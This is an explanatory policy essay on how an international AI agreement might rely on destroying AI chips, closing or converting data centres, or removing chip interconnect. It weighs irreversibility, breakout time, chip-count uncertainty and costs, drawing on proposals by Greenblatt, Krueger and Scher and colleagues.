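# Destroying AI Chips versus Closing or Converting Data Centres in an International AI Agreement

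## What the hardware consists of and what makes a step irreversible

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) could require states to refrain from building or using the most capable AI systems. These systems depend on thousands of AI chips, which are processors built for training and running AI models, housed in data centres. Because the chips are expensive, specialised and countable, the main obligations in several proposals concern the hardware. States might destroy the chips, dismantle the networks that connect them, close data centres, or keep the machines running for declared uses, which states report and inspectors may check. These steps differ in cost, and even more in how quickly a government could reverse them.

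No agreement in force requires countries to destroy AI chips or to close or convert data centres. Calls in 2026 to slow AI have made the choice between these measures a practical question. One such call, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, describes how inspectors could make unapproved training runs very hard to hide.

### Why lasting steps might come first

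Most arms control treaties let a party leave. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), a state may withdraw on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Withdrawal ends a state's legal duties under a treaty, but does not by itself undo what the state did to its equipment while it was a member.

Two agreements between the United States and Russia show the difference. In 1993 Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium and sell it to the United States as reactor fuel. Mayhew and Sokov (2025), in *Understanding the Principle of Irreversibility*, treat that disposal as irreversible once American power reactors had used the fuel. After that, no dispute between the two countries could bring the uranium back. In 2000 each country agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium, but they then disagreed over whether the disposal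 methods were irreversible, and Russia suspended the agreement in 2016 before they had settled the question.

The argument for requiring physical losses early in an AI agreement is that governments sign when they are alarmed, but the alarm may fade, or one side may come to think it could win a race after all. A state that leaves would have to rebuild what it had lost, whereas after only promises and inspections it could soon return to its earlier position.

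A state that destroys its chips and then learns that a rival hid some is worse off than one that only switched them off. Muti, Christopher and Stott (2023) point out in *The Role of Verification in Supporting Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* that states with little confidence in others' compliance therefore have reason to accept only shallow disarmament and keep a latent capability as a hedge. In their sequence, states declare their holdings and the declarations are checked before anything is dismantled. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) raise the same worry in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that would halt AI development well short of systems that surpass humans at everything. They expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding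 chips. Even if destroying chips is the first step in disarmament, it therefore has to come after the chips are counted.

### The hardware, from the chip outwards

An AI chip contains thousands of small arithmetic units that multiply and add in parallel. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the processor in the same package, where they hold the model's numbers and feed them to the arithmetic units fast enough to keep them busy. Because the processor and memory are packaged together, crushing the chip also destroys the memory. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of HBM and draws up to 700 watts. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one H100, and a state's compute stock is the total computing power of the AI chips it holds.

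A typical H100 server holds eight AI chips, along with ordinary processors, storage and power supplies. The interconnect carries data between chips. It consists of the very short links inside a server and the switches, cables and optical parts that connect servers to each other. A cluster is a large group of AI chips joined by fast links so that they can work on one task. Without the interconnect, every chip still works, but only on jobs small enough for one chip or one server.

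The building that houses a cluster is unusual mainly in its electricity supply and cooling. A hundred thousand H100s at full power draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers. The site therefore needs transformers, a cooling plant, and either a large grid connection or its own generators. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach AI policy, counts data centres and their power sources as visible physical infrastructure. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, nevertheless favour tracking chips over looking for secret buildings. Covert data centres may be hard to detect, and newer training methods let several distant sites act as one, but the chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch.

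The chip supply chain is the outermost layer of the hardware. A finished AI chip needs one chip factory (a "fab") for the processor, another for the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and advanced packaging to put them together. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the HBM. Because the world's compute stock is growing fast, a measure that covers only installed chips leaves out much of the compute a state could have a few years later.

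### Training and inference

To train a model, chips process large amounts of text or other data and, after each batch, adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Each chip calculates its own corrections, called gradients, and the cluster has to combine them before the next round, so a large training run moves enormous amounts of data between chips. Inference means using the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. The text that goes in and out is tiny compared with the data chips exchange during training.

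The same chips can both train and run AI models, so a promise to do only one is hard to verify. One way to check is to use the difference in network traffic between the two. Scher and Thiergart outline a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and an outside connection with enough bandwidth for text but far too little for gradients.

Proposals usually measure training in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in a run. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the limit is below what some existing models used. They would also ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site, a quantity that cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.

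Estimating training time shows how the two limits relate. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and a well-run cluster might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, sixteen chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, while ten thousand would take about three days.

Scher and colleagues focused their draft agreement on training, the source of new capabilities, because they hoped AI development would stop before anyone had trained a dangerous model. They write that controls must also cover inference once a model exists that could do catastrophic harm merely by running. The same applies, they say, once models can do a substantial part of AI research, since they could find more efficient algorithms and so make up for missing hardware. An agreement reached that late could no longer treat data centres that run only inference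 as harmless.

### Irreversibility as a matter of degree

The term "irreversibility" comes from nuclear disarmament. In 1994 American and Russian officials set up a joint working group on safeguards, transparency and irreversibility to keep fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that makes a bomb work) from going back into new weapons once the military had given it up. The NPT's members took up the term at their 2000 review conference. Under the fifth of the 13 practical steps they adopted, irreversibility should apply to nuclear disarmament and to related agreements that limit or cut arms, whether nuclear or not.

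Norway and the United Kingdom note in *Irreversibility in the context of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2021) that the treaty never mentions irreversibility and that the conference did not explain what the principle requires or how to achieve it. They think few steps, if any, can be wholly irreversible, physically or even legally.

Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011), in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, had already proposed a way round the difficulty. They gave up the dictionary sense of the word and treated irreversibility as a scale, with readily reversible actions at the low end and actions that are very costly and difficult to reverse at the high end. In 2018 a working group of the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification named four criteria: the cost, the difficulty and the time of rebuilding a capability, and the likelihood that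 others would detect the attempt. Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein (2025) report them in *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*. Difficulty mostly turns up as delay or expense, which leaves three measures for judging a hardware step:

- time: how long a state would need to undo it
- cost: how much money, material and skilled labour the undoing would take
- visibility: how likely other states are to notice, and how early

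Muti and colleagues compare two ways of putting highly enriched uranium out of use: storing it under seal and diluting it. Breaking a seal is quick and cheap, whereas diluted uranium has to be enriched again. Locking a data centre and shredding its chips differ in much the same way, because a locked data centre can be reopened but shredded chips have to be replaced.

The measures can give different results for the same step. A seal that inspectors watch by camera scores badly on time and cost but well on visibility. That makes it useful against a state that cheats in secret, but much less so against one that withdraws openly, because that state has already announced what it is doing and the inspectors go home. Cliff and colleagues argue that monitoring may deter a reversal but cannot by itself prevent one. Muti and colleagues see a closer tie between inspection and lasting steps, since governments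 that trust the inspections feel less need to hedge and may accept deeper cuts. The two positions are compatible, because inspection can help bring about a lasting step but is a poor substitute for one after a state withdraws.

Muti and colleagues note that several measures that are each fairly easy to reverse can together leave a state far from having a weapon, and that every extra reversal is another chance to be caught. It is less certain that combining measures adds delay, because a state that can order new chips while it rewires the building waits only for the slower of the two.

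New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* argues that irreversibility in the strong sense is a fiction, because people can rebuild anything they once built from scratch, and more easily now that they know it works. The objection has less force if irreversibility is measured by how long a step would take to undo, how much that would cost and how visible it would be. But it does mean that estimates of the time needed should assume a state that still has the designs and the engineers. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, adds that practical know-how fades when nobody exercises it, and that a technology becomes really hard to revive only when its materials, skills and institutions have themselves decayed. AI hardware would be easier to revive, because most of the relevant skill stays in daily use as long as the chip industry goes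 on making processors for phones and cars.

Norway's *Joint Statement on the principle of Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, delivered for 39 countries at the 2026 NPT review conference, treats irreversibility as a matter of degree. It describes a spectrum of measures that make rebuilding as difficult as possible, and states that "Nothing is ever truly irreversible". The conference ended in deadlock over Iran (Goodman, 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*).

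### Breakout time

Breakout time is the time between a state's decision to break or leave an agreement and its reaching the forbidden capability. Irreversibility belongs to a single step, while breakout time depends on everything the state has left. For a forbidden training run it has two main parts:

breakout time = time to restore the hardware + time to train the model

Other governments can't respond until they notice a violation, so the time they have is the breakout time minus the delay in detection.

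Training can be quick. Ten thousand H100s pass the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in about three days, as worked out above, and a run a thousand times larger would take 100,000 of them nine or ten months. If the hardware is standing ready, training takes up nearly all of the breakout time. A lasting step is meant to lengthen the time needed to get the hardware ready.

Scher and colleagues admit that their draft agreement, which lets existing chips remain, may leave the breakout time too short. They estimate that if states decommissioned both the existing chips and the chip supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. They give no calculation for this estimate, and it doesn't apply to a case where states destroy the chips but the factories keep running. They kept the chips to preserve the safe uses of current AI, and they rely on verification and the will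 to enforce the agreement.

Better algorithms shorten breakout time even if the hardware stays the same. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a state that had given up 99 per cent of its compute could, a little over four years later, do with the remaining 1 per cent what it once did with the whole stock. It would probably take longer than that, because research might slow down with so few chips for experiments. Algorithmic progress is still the reason their draft agreement restricts research as well as hardware.

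### The candidate steps

In arms control, elimination means physically destroying a forbidden item, and conversion means changing it so that it can be kept for a permitted use. Decommissioning a data centre means taking it out of service, with or without destroying its chips. The table starts with the power switch and ends with the chip factory, but this order is not a ranking.

| Step | What the state does | What it still has |
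|---|---|---|
| Powering off | Shuts the cluster down, perhaps under seals or cameras | Everything, in place |
| Conversion to declared uses | Runs the data centre only for reported purposes, under inspection | A working cluster |
| Limiting or removing the interconnect | Narrows or takes out the links between groups of chips | Chips, servers, building |
| Storing chips | Removes the chips and keeps them under seal | Chips and an empty building |
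| Relocating chips | Moves them to places where another party could seize or disable them | Chips, at a rival's mercy |
| Destroying chips | Crushes, shreds or melts processor and memory | Building, power, access to new chips |
| Closing the data centre | Strips out power and cooling equipment, or demolishes the site | Any chips it moved elsewhere |
| Halting chip production | Stops making AI chips but keeps the factories | Existing chips and idle or repurposed factories |
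| Dismantling chip factories | Removes or destroys the production tools | Existing chips and the engineers' knowledge |

A state could take any of these steps for all or part of its hardware, but several make little sense alone. For example, there is little point in destroying chips while factories keep supplying new ones, or in closing a data centre after its chips have been moved elsewhere.

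## The case for destroying chips

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has proposed that the United States and China each destroy a fraction of their AI chips once AI reaches an agreed level of capability. He was responding to the common complaint that nobody could verify or enforce an agreement between the two countries to slow AI. His deal would need much less inspection than most. Inspectors only have to witness a chip's destruction once, but to verify that a working data centre isn't making AI more capable, they have to keep checking what its chips are computing for as long as the agreement lasts.

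Greenblatt thinks a comprehensive agreement would probably be better if governments could carry it out well, because the chips could still be used for safety research or ordinary commercial work. His proposal matters most if governments can't carry out such an agreement well.

In its simplest form, the deal would let each country use its surviving chips for anything, including training, so AI development would slow down without any of it being illegal. Negotiators would still have to agree on what fraction of chips to destroy and what level of capability would trigger the destruction. The capability level may be harder to settle, because a company learns what its new model can do before anyone else does, and a government that would lose half its chips when a model passes some test has a reason to delay the test.

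Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, has taken up the same idea under the title "Cull the GPUs" (graphics processing units, the most common type of AI chip). He leads the AI Futures Project, which has since published a larger plan, *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

### Fewer chips or none

In April 2026 David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, argued for getting rid of both AI chips and the factories that make them, which he calls systematically dismantling the compute supply chain.

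Krueger was reacting to a documentary about AI that, as he saw it, offered only two choices. Governments could watch everything people do with AI, or they could let everyone do as they like and accept that terrorists may one day use it to make biological weapons. Krueger proposes removing the hardware instead, which would leave little to watch. He thinks this is possible because the hardware comes from so few places. TSMC makes the most advanced chips with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and ASML depends on optics from the German company Zeiss. If governments do nothing now, he expects them either to drift into mass surveillance as dangerous AI gets cheaper, or to start bombing data centres after some disaster.

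The plan would need an international commitment that countries could verify. Governments would buy out the companies and pay people who hand in unaccounted-for chips, perhaps well above the market price. Krueger accepts that governments might also have to monitor former industry workers in case some of them start again in secret. This surveillance would cover far fewer people than a system for monitoring everyone who uses AI.

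One reader asked whether TSMC would have to close altogether, since Krueger expects phones and laptops to stay on sale. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that monitors could let a factory keep making other advanced chips while checking that it makes no AI chips. Scher and colleagues think monitors could tell the two apart, because current AI chips have a lot of high-bandwidth memory and specialised parts for multiplying matrices. But a factory that keeps making phone processors would also keep most of its tools and staff, so this milder version of Krueger's plan would be easier to reverse.

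Greenblatt wants the cut to slow both countries down at a dangerous moment, while Krueger wants the dismantling to make the forbidden training impossible for everyone for a long time.

A rough calculation suggests that even a very deep cut would leave China able to repeat what developers have already done. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a detailed public count from 2026, puts the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Destroying 90 per cent would leave 280,000. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier for a well-run cluster, those chips working together would pass 10^24 FLOP, the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, in about two and a half hours. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which the same chips could complete in about 52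 days. China would lose the capacity for much larger runs and for the many experiments that companies run alongside them.

The loss of capacity would also be temporary. Epoch AI estimates that the world's compute stock tripled in 2025, so at that year's pace factories would replace half of the year-end stock in about nine months.

Total destruction is meant to avoid this. If the factories are destroyed too, a state that wants to break out must first rebuild a chip industry, which Scher and colleagues describe as lengthy and conspicuous. Their draft agreement keeps both chips and factories. But they say in their commentary that gathering chips into monitored sites is currently the only feasible way to verify an agreement "short of physically destroying all existing stockpiles", because the security features of today's chips are too weak for remote monitoring. If governments refuse to let inspectors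 in, destruction is the remaining option.

Cutting both countries' chips by the same fraction would also preserve the ratio between them. ChinaTalk puts China's share at 2.8 million H100-equivalents out of a world total of about 20 million, or 14 per cent, and supposes that the United States has some access to most of the rest. After a 90 per cent cut everywhere, China would still have 14 per cent, which American negotiators might like better than Chinese negotiators would. The absolute gap, however, would shrink from about 14 million H100-equivalents to 1.4 million.

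### What it takes to ruin a chip

The processor of an AI chip consists of one or more pieces of silicon called logic dies. As Epoch AI explains, the logic dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit on an interposer, a thin base with thousands of fine wires that connect them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have two large logic dies and eight memory stacks. To destroy a chip permanently, a state has to ruin all the logic dies and memory stacks. Cutting the wires in the interposer would stop the chip from working but might leave these expensive parts intact.

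Those parts matter because some chip makers are short of them. According to Epoch AI, a shortage of memory is holding back Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its computing output might stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. In 2026 the company is expected to build some 430,000 of its Ascend 910C chips using leftover Samsung memory and smuggled HBM stacks. An Nvidia H100 carries 80 gigabytes of HBM and a 910C carries 128, so on capacity alone, 100,000 scrapped H100s would provide enough memory for 62,500 of the Huawei chips.

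Reusing the memory would be harder than that sum implies, because each generation of memory fits only some processors. Epoch AI notes, for example, that Huawei's old stock of Samsung memory doesn't suit its newer Ascend 950DT. A workshop would also have to remove each stack from its package without breaking it, and it is hard to know how often that would succeed. This uncertainty wouldn't matter if a rule required states to destroy the memory.

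Salvaged processors could be useful even without HBM. Huawei's Ascend 950PR probably uses memory that is slower and cheaper than HBM. Huawei designed the chip for the stage of inference in which the model reads the user's text, where slow memory matters less, and plans to ship 750,000 of them in 2026. A processor that had lost its original memory might be used for the same stage.

The right fragment size depends on the size of the components. The largest logic dies measure about 850 square millimetres, or nearly 3 centimetres on a side, while a memory stack is only about a centimetre across. A shredder that produced 2-centimetre fragments would wreck every large processor but could let some memory stacks through whole. Shredding the chips into fragments of a few millimetres would leave nothing usable.

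Companies already routinely destroy computer hardware, mostly to get rid of the data on it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology includes shredding, pulverising, melting and incineration in its guidelines for disposing of storage devices. It also provides a model certificate for recording the maker, the serial number, the method and the people who did and checked the work. For solid-state drives holding classified data, the US National Security Agency specifies particles no larger than 2 millimetres, which would be fine enough to destroy HBM too. Owners rarely destroy AI chips, because the chips' memory loses its contents when the power goes off and the owners would rather resell them.

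Certificates of destruction would need some adapting. A disposal contractor works for the owner of the hardware and gives the owner a certificate to show an auditor. Under an AI agreement, the certificate has to satisfy a rival government, which will want its own inspectors present. They would read the serial numbers, test a sample of the chips before destruction, and inspect the remains.

Under Article V(7) of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, broken, defective, surplus and decommissioned AI chips count as working chips until the agreement's technical body has had their destruction certified. States may destroy chips only under oversight and by approved methods, and they must file a destruction certificate for each case. They may not salvage or resell any component unless the technical body expressly allows it. The draft leaves the methods to an annex that has not yet been written.

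States would be forbidden to destroy their own chips in private, even though everyone wants fewer chips, because inspectors could not tell a destroyed chip from one that had been moved elsewhere. Each state would have to register its clusters within 120 days, listing locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and update the register at least every 90 days. Every chip that leaves the register would then need a certificate or a recorded transfer. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repairs them and uses them in an unmonitored building.

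Article V(7) would need a small change in a deal like Greenblatt's. Suppose a country has 100 chips, 10 of them dead, and agrees to destroy half. If dead chips count the same as working ones, it can meet its obligation by handing over the 10 dead chips and 40 working ones. It keeps 50 of its 90 working chips, or 56 per cent. A destruction quota should count only chips that have been tested and found to work.

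### Why inspectors need the total

Greenblatt is right that the destruction of an individual chip is easy to check, because inspectors can watch it go into a shredder and be nearly certain that it will never run again. But they can't verify that a country has destroyed an agreed fraction of its chips without knowing how many it had. Greenblatt acknowledges this, and his deal assumes that both countries know roughly how many chips the other side's developers control. He considers getting these estimates achievable, though not trivial, and worth starting on now.

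Let u be the share of a country's stock that inspectors have failed to count, and f the fraction of the counted chips that the country destroys. All of the uncounted chips survive, along with the undestroyed part of the rest:

remaining share = u + (1 − f)(1 − u)

Multiplied out, this is (1 − f) + uf. The agreement meant to leave 1 − f, so the excess is uf.

| Share of the stock uncounted | Left after a 50% cut | Left after a 90% cut | Left after destroying every counted chip |
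|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| 5% | 52.5% | 14.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 55% | 19% | 10% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 32.5% | 25% |

Greenblatt expects intelligence agencies to get within 5 per cent of the true number of chips fairly easily, and thinks that is good enough for a minimal version of the deal. The table supports this for a 50 per cent cut, where a country with 5 per cent of its chips uncounted keeps 52.5 per cent of its stock, 5 per cent more than the agreement allows. After a 90 per cent cut, the same error leaves it with 14.5 per cent of its stock, 45 per cent more than allowed.

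Deeper cuts also make a small miscount matter more between rivals. Suppose two countries have 100 chips each, but one has declared only 95. If both halve their declared stocks, they are left with 50 and 52.5. If both destroy 90 per cent, they are left with 10 and 14.5. If both destroy everything they declared, one has no chips and the other has 5. A plan like Krueger's therefore needs a far better count than Greenblatt's does. Krueger concedes that any such effort will miss something, and will miss more the longer governments wait.

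If a count fell short of ChinaTalk's total for China by 5 per cent, 140,000 H100-equivalents would be missing. Gathered in one well-run cluster, they could match the training of Grok 4 in about three and a half months. But the missing chips may be scattered among small owners or no longer work, or the estimate may have included chips that never existed. A cluster of 140,000 H100s would draw close to 100 megawatts for the chips alone, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate sites a tenth of that size or even smaller. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Inspectors who have missed some chips may therefore still catch a state that tries to bring them together.

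A rival may also overestimate how many chips a country has. If its estimate is 5 per cent too high, an honest government that hands over every chip it promised will appear to be hiding some. It can't hand over the missing chips because they don't exist, and if the agreement requires a deep cut, the apparent shortfall would be large compared with the number of chips the government is allowed to keep.

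Negotiators could avoid the problem by agreeing to destroy a fixed number of chips rather than a fraction. If each country promised to destroy a million H100-equivalents, inspectors could fully verify the promise without knowing how many chips the country had. But other countries would not know how many it had left, and a government that suspected its rival of having far more than it admitted would have little reason to sign.

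It also matters whether a quota counts chips or computing power. ChinaTalk lists about 1.97 million AI chips that Chinese buyers acquired legally from Nvidia and its American competitor AMD. Three quarters of them are H20s, a model that Nvidia weakened to satisfy American export rules, but these provide less than half of the computing power. If a quota counted chips, China could fill most of it with H20s and give up comparatively little training capacity. Counting in H100-equivalents corrects for this, but imperfectly, because an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models, according to ChinaTalk.

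### How far the public estimates differ

Public estimates have margins of error much wider than 5 per cent. ChinaTalk's central figure for China is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, or from 36 per cent below the central figure to 71 per cent above it. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, which worked backwards from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models, also came to about 2.8 million. It is encouraging that the two estimates match, but ChinaTalk is confident of its number only to within an order of magnitude.

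The uncertainty is very uneven across the four sources that ChinaTalk adds up:

| Source of China's compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

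Legal purchases show up in the accounts of listed companies, so the range of estimates for them is fairly narrow. For smuggled chips, the high estimate is seven times the low one. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of a single piece of news, that executives of the server maker Supermicro had allegedly plotted to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. If an agreement covered only chips inside China and the count missed all the smuggled ones, a quarter of the stock would be uncounted. Cutting the counted chips by 90 per cent would then leave nearly a third of the stock, as the bottom row of the earlier table shows. This is close to a worst case, because American prosecutors, Nvidia and the Chinese government each know something about the smuggled chips. It is also unclear how well those chips would work in a large cluster, since Nvidia wouldn't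 repair them.

It also isn't obvious which country's total should include the chips abroad. Many are in data centres in Southeast Asia that Chinese companies have built or rented, including a large site in Malaysia that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses together with the American company Oracle. Greenblatt refers to chips that a country's developers control, which would put these in China's total. A treaty that counted chips by location would put those at the Malaysian site in Malaysia's total, and Malaysia might not be a party, so the agreement would have to specify who destroys them.

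Estimates of what Chinese factories produce have differed even more. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, as Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* reported. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000. Estimates for the same year by the research firm SemiAnalysis and by Bloomberg differed by 50 per cent. In December 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations also used the 800,000 figure, then at the high end of several estimates. The Wire China reports that even with that figure, he put Huawei's output at just 5.3 per cent of the processing power that Nvidia produced.

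Part of the gap between 200,000 and 800,000 may come from counting different things. Kessler was talking about production capacity, whereas Huawei built many of its chips from stockpiled foreign parts, including processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Whatever its cause, the gap is large for a treaty. If the 600,000 disputed chips were all 910Cs, they would amount to about 460,000 H100-equivalents, or 16 per cent of ChinaTalk's total for China. That error, from one company's output in one year, would be three times Greenblatt's margin.

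Epoch AI's central estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Huawei chips, in line with the shipments the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei expects. The figures for Nvidia are 4.5 million chips sold in 2025 and 5.9 million for 2026. The difference is much larger in computing power, at about 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei in 2026 and 23 million for Nvidia.

A count of the world's AI chips quickly goes out of date. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and a later count by ChinaTalk put it at 20 million. Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's output for 2026 is larger than either total. Without updates, a register that was complete at the start of the year would omit roughly half of the world's AI computing power by the end, so a destruction deal needs a register that adds new chips as they leave the factory.

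The American stock should be easier to count, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all listed companies with auditors, together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But outsiders depend on estimates here too. Chip companies don't consistently disclose what they sell, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* infers Nvidia's and AMD's sales from revenue and gives 90 per cent ranges for its figures where it can. China might also reasonably distrust production records that American companies wrote and American officials passed on.

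High-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs to be counted separately. In the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI could not assign about 38 per cent of the HBM supply to any of the chip makers it follows, which is consistent with reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before new export controls. A state that stores both memory and processors effectively has AI chips, but neither stockpile would appear in a register of finished chips.

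Governments can do better than newsletters and research groups because they can compel companies to report. Scher and Thiergart describe a registry in which owners list their chips and where they keep them, and Scher and colleagues would check such declarations against several years of sales records from chip makers and server companies. Greenblatt adds that governments probably won't start seriously concealing chips until quite late, so ordinary paperwork from the early years will still exist. He also expects a government that wants a deal to help its rival with the count.

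This is plausible for most of the chips. It is less convincing for smuggled chips, whose owners have avoided paperwork from the start, and for a deal that governments put together in a few weeks after a scare. For now the evidence supports cutting the stock by about half, since a 10 per cent miscount would still leave only 55 per cent of it, but cuts of 90 per cent or more would need a thorough inventory first.

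### What destruction would cost

Nuclear arms reductions are the obvious model for destroying chips, and discussion of Greenblatt's proposal turned to START and New START, the treaties under which the United States and Russia cut their long-range nuclear forces. One critic called this a bad analogy because warheads beyond what a country needs for deterrence have no economic use, except that their uranium can become reactor fuel. Even an old AI chip, by contrast, can do useful civilian work, so destroying it makes the economy permanently poorer.

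Neither Greenblatt nor Krueger puts a figure on the loss, but prices give a rough idea. An H100 cost around $30,000 in mid-2025. Newer chips give more for the money: Epoch AI puts Nvidia's B300 at roughly $40,000, and if it is worth 2.5 H100s, as ChinaTalk assumes for the closely related B200, that comes to $16,000 per H100-equivalent. On a world stock of 20 million, the cost of replacing the destroyed chips would be:

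- $160 billion to $300 billion for a 50 per cent cut
- $290 billion to $540 billion for a 90 per cent cut
- $320 billion to $600 billion for all of them

With the chips that Nvidia is adding in 2026, the sums by the end of the year might be twice as large.

The buildings would lose value too. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI lists, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. It cost $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including the building, power supply and cooling. A site without its chips would still have its transformers and grid connection, but these would be worth much less with nothing to power.

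Replacement cost only approximates the real loss. It overstates the loss from a small cut, since owners would give up their least valuable work first, and probably understates the loss from a very deep one, which would reach services that people and companies depend on. The price of a chip also includes what buyers hope to earn by training better models. Any agreement that stops such training removes that part of the value, whether or not the chips are destroyed. The additional loss from destroying the chips is their permitted uses, such as running existing models or, sometimes, simulating weather and physics.

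Even if every country destroyed the same fraction of its chips, American companies would bear most of the loss because they own most of the chips. The US government would probably have to compensate them. Scher and colleagues, discussing the milder step of moving chips into monitored buildings, point out that the Constitution allows the state to take private property for public purposes only with appropriate compensation. Krueger's buyouts would also pay the owners. Spending hundreds of billions of dollars would be harder to justify if factories could replace the chips within a year or so than if the measure lasted decades, which is an argument for dealing with the factories before the chips.

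Defenders of destruction reply that the critic is right about chips but that START is still worth studying, since its negotiators had to solve similar problems of counting and witnessing. They also argue that the damage would stay within AI. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that AI chips are so specialised that governments could stop their production with little effect on consumer hardware. Krueger says that undoing a decade of progress in AI hardware would cost consumers "just AI", because phones and laptops haven't improved much lately. This argument would have been more persuasive a few years ago, but people now use AI for much of their everyday work and would notice its absence.

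Greenblatt's answer concedes the most, because he accepts the loss in exchange for a deal that two governments that distrust each other could verify. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how well inspectors could monitor chips left running, as Scher and colleagues' draft relies on them to do.

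## The case for taking apart the networks between chips

One way to make that monitoring easier is to leave the chips in place but remove or slow the links that let thousands of them train one model. Owners could still use the chips to run finished models, so they would lose much less than if the chips were destroyed. Inspectors could check cables and switches without seeing anyone's code or data. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the more promising ways for a data centre to show that it isn't doing a large training run. But they propose it as an aid to inspection, and admit that a government leaving an agreement could easily undo it.

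### Two kinds of link

The fastest links are inside a server or rack. In an H100 server, the AI chips sit on one circuit board and exchange data through switch chips soldered to the same board, so a technician cannot unplug the links. The AI chips could be taken off the board undamaged, but they would need a similar board to run again. Nvidia's newer NVL72 rack spreads 72 chips over 18 trays and connects the trays with copper cables and separate switches. A technician could remove the cables and switches without harming the chips, which would leave each tray of four chips largely cut off from the others.

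The links between servers or racks are easier to remove because nearly all of their parts plug in, including the optical modules that turn electrical signals into light. An H100 server usually has one 400 gigabit-per-second (Gbit/s) port per chip, or 3,200 Gbit/s in total. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* counts 72 such ports on an NVL72 rack, or 28,800 Gbit/s.

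Chips in the same server often split the calculations of a single layer of the model, so they have to exchange results constantly. Between servers, developers more often use data parallelism, in which each group of chips has its own copy of the model and its own share of the data. The groups only need to combine their gradients after each batch. Removing the links between racks stops this exchange but leaves each rack working as before.

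If each chip in an NVL72 rack is worth 2.5 H100s, as ChinaTalk assumes, the rack equals 180 H100s. At 40 per cent efficiency, it would take about 220 years to match the training of Grok 4 and a little over five months to pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. Isolating the racks would therefore rule out the largest training runs, but it wouldn't by itself enforce the draft's limit.

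### The proposed limits

Article VII(4)(a) of the draft by Scher and colleagues lets the agreement's technical body restrict bandwidth (the amount of data a link carries each second) and latency (the delay before the data arrives) between chips or between chips and the data centre's network. These restrictions are meant to separate permitted inference from prohibited training, but the article doesn't specify numerical limits.

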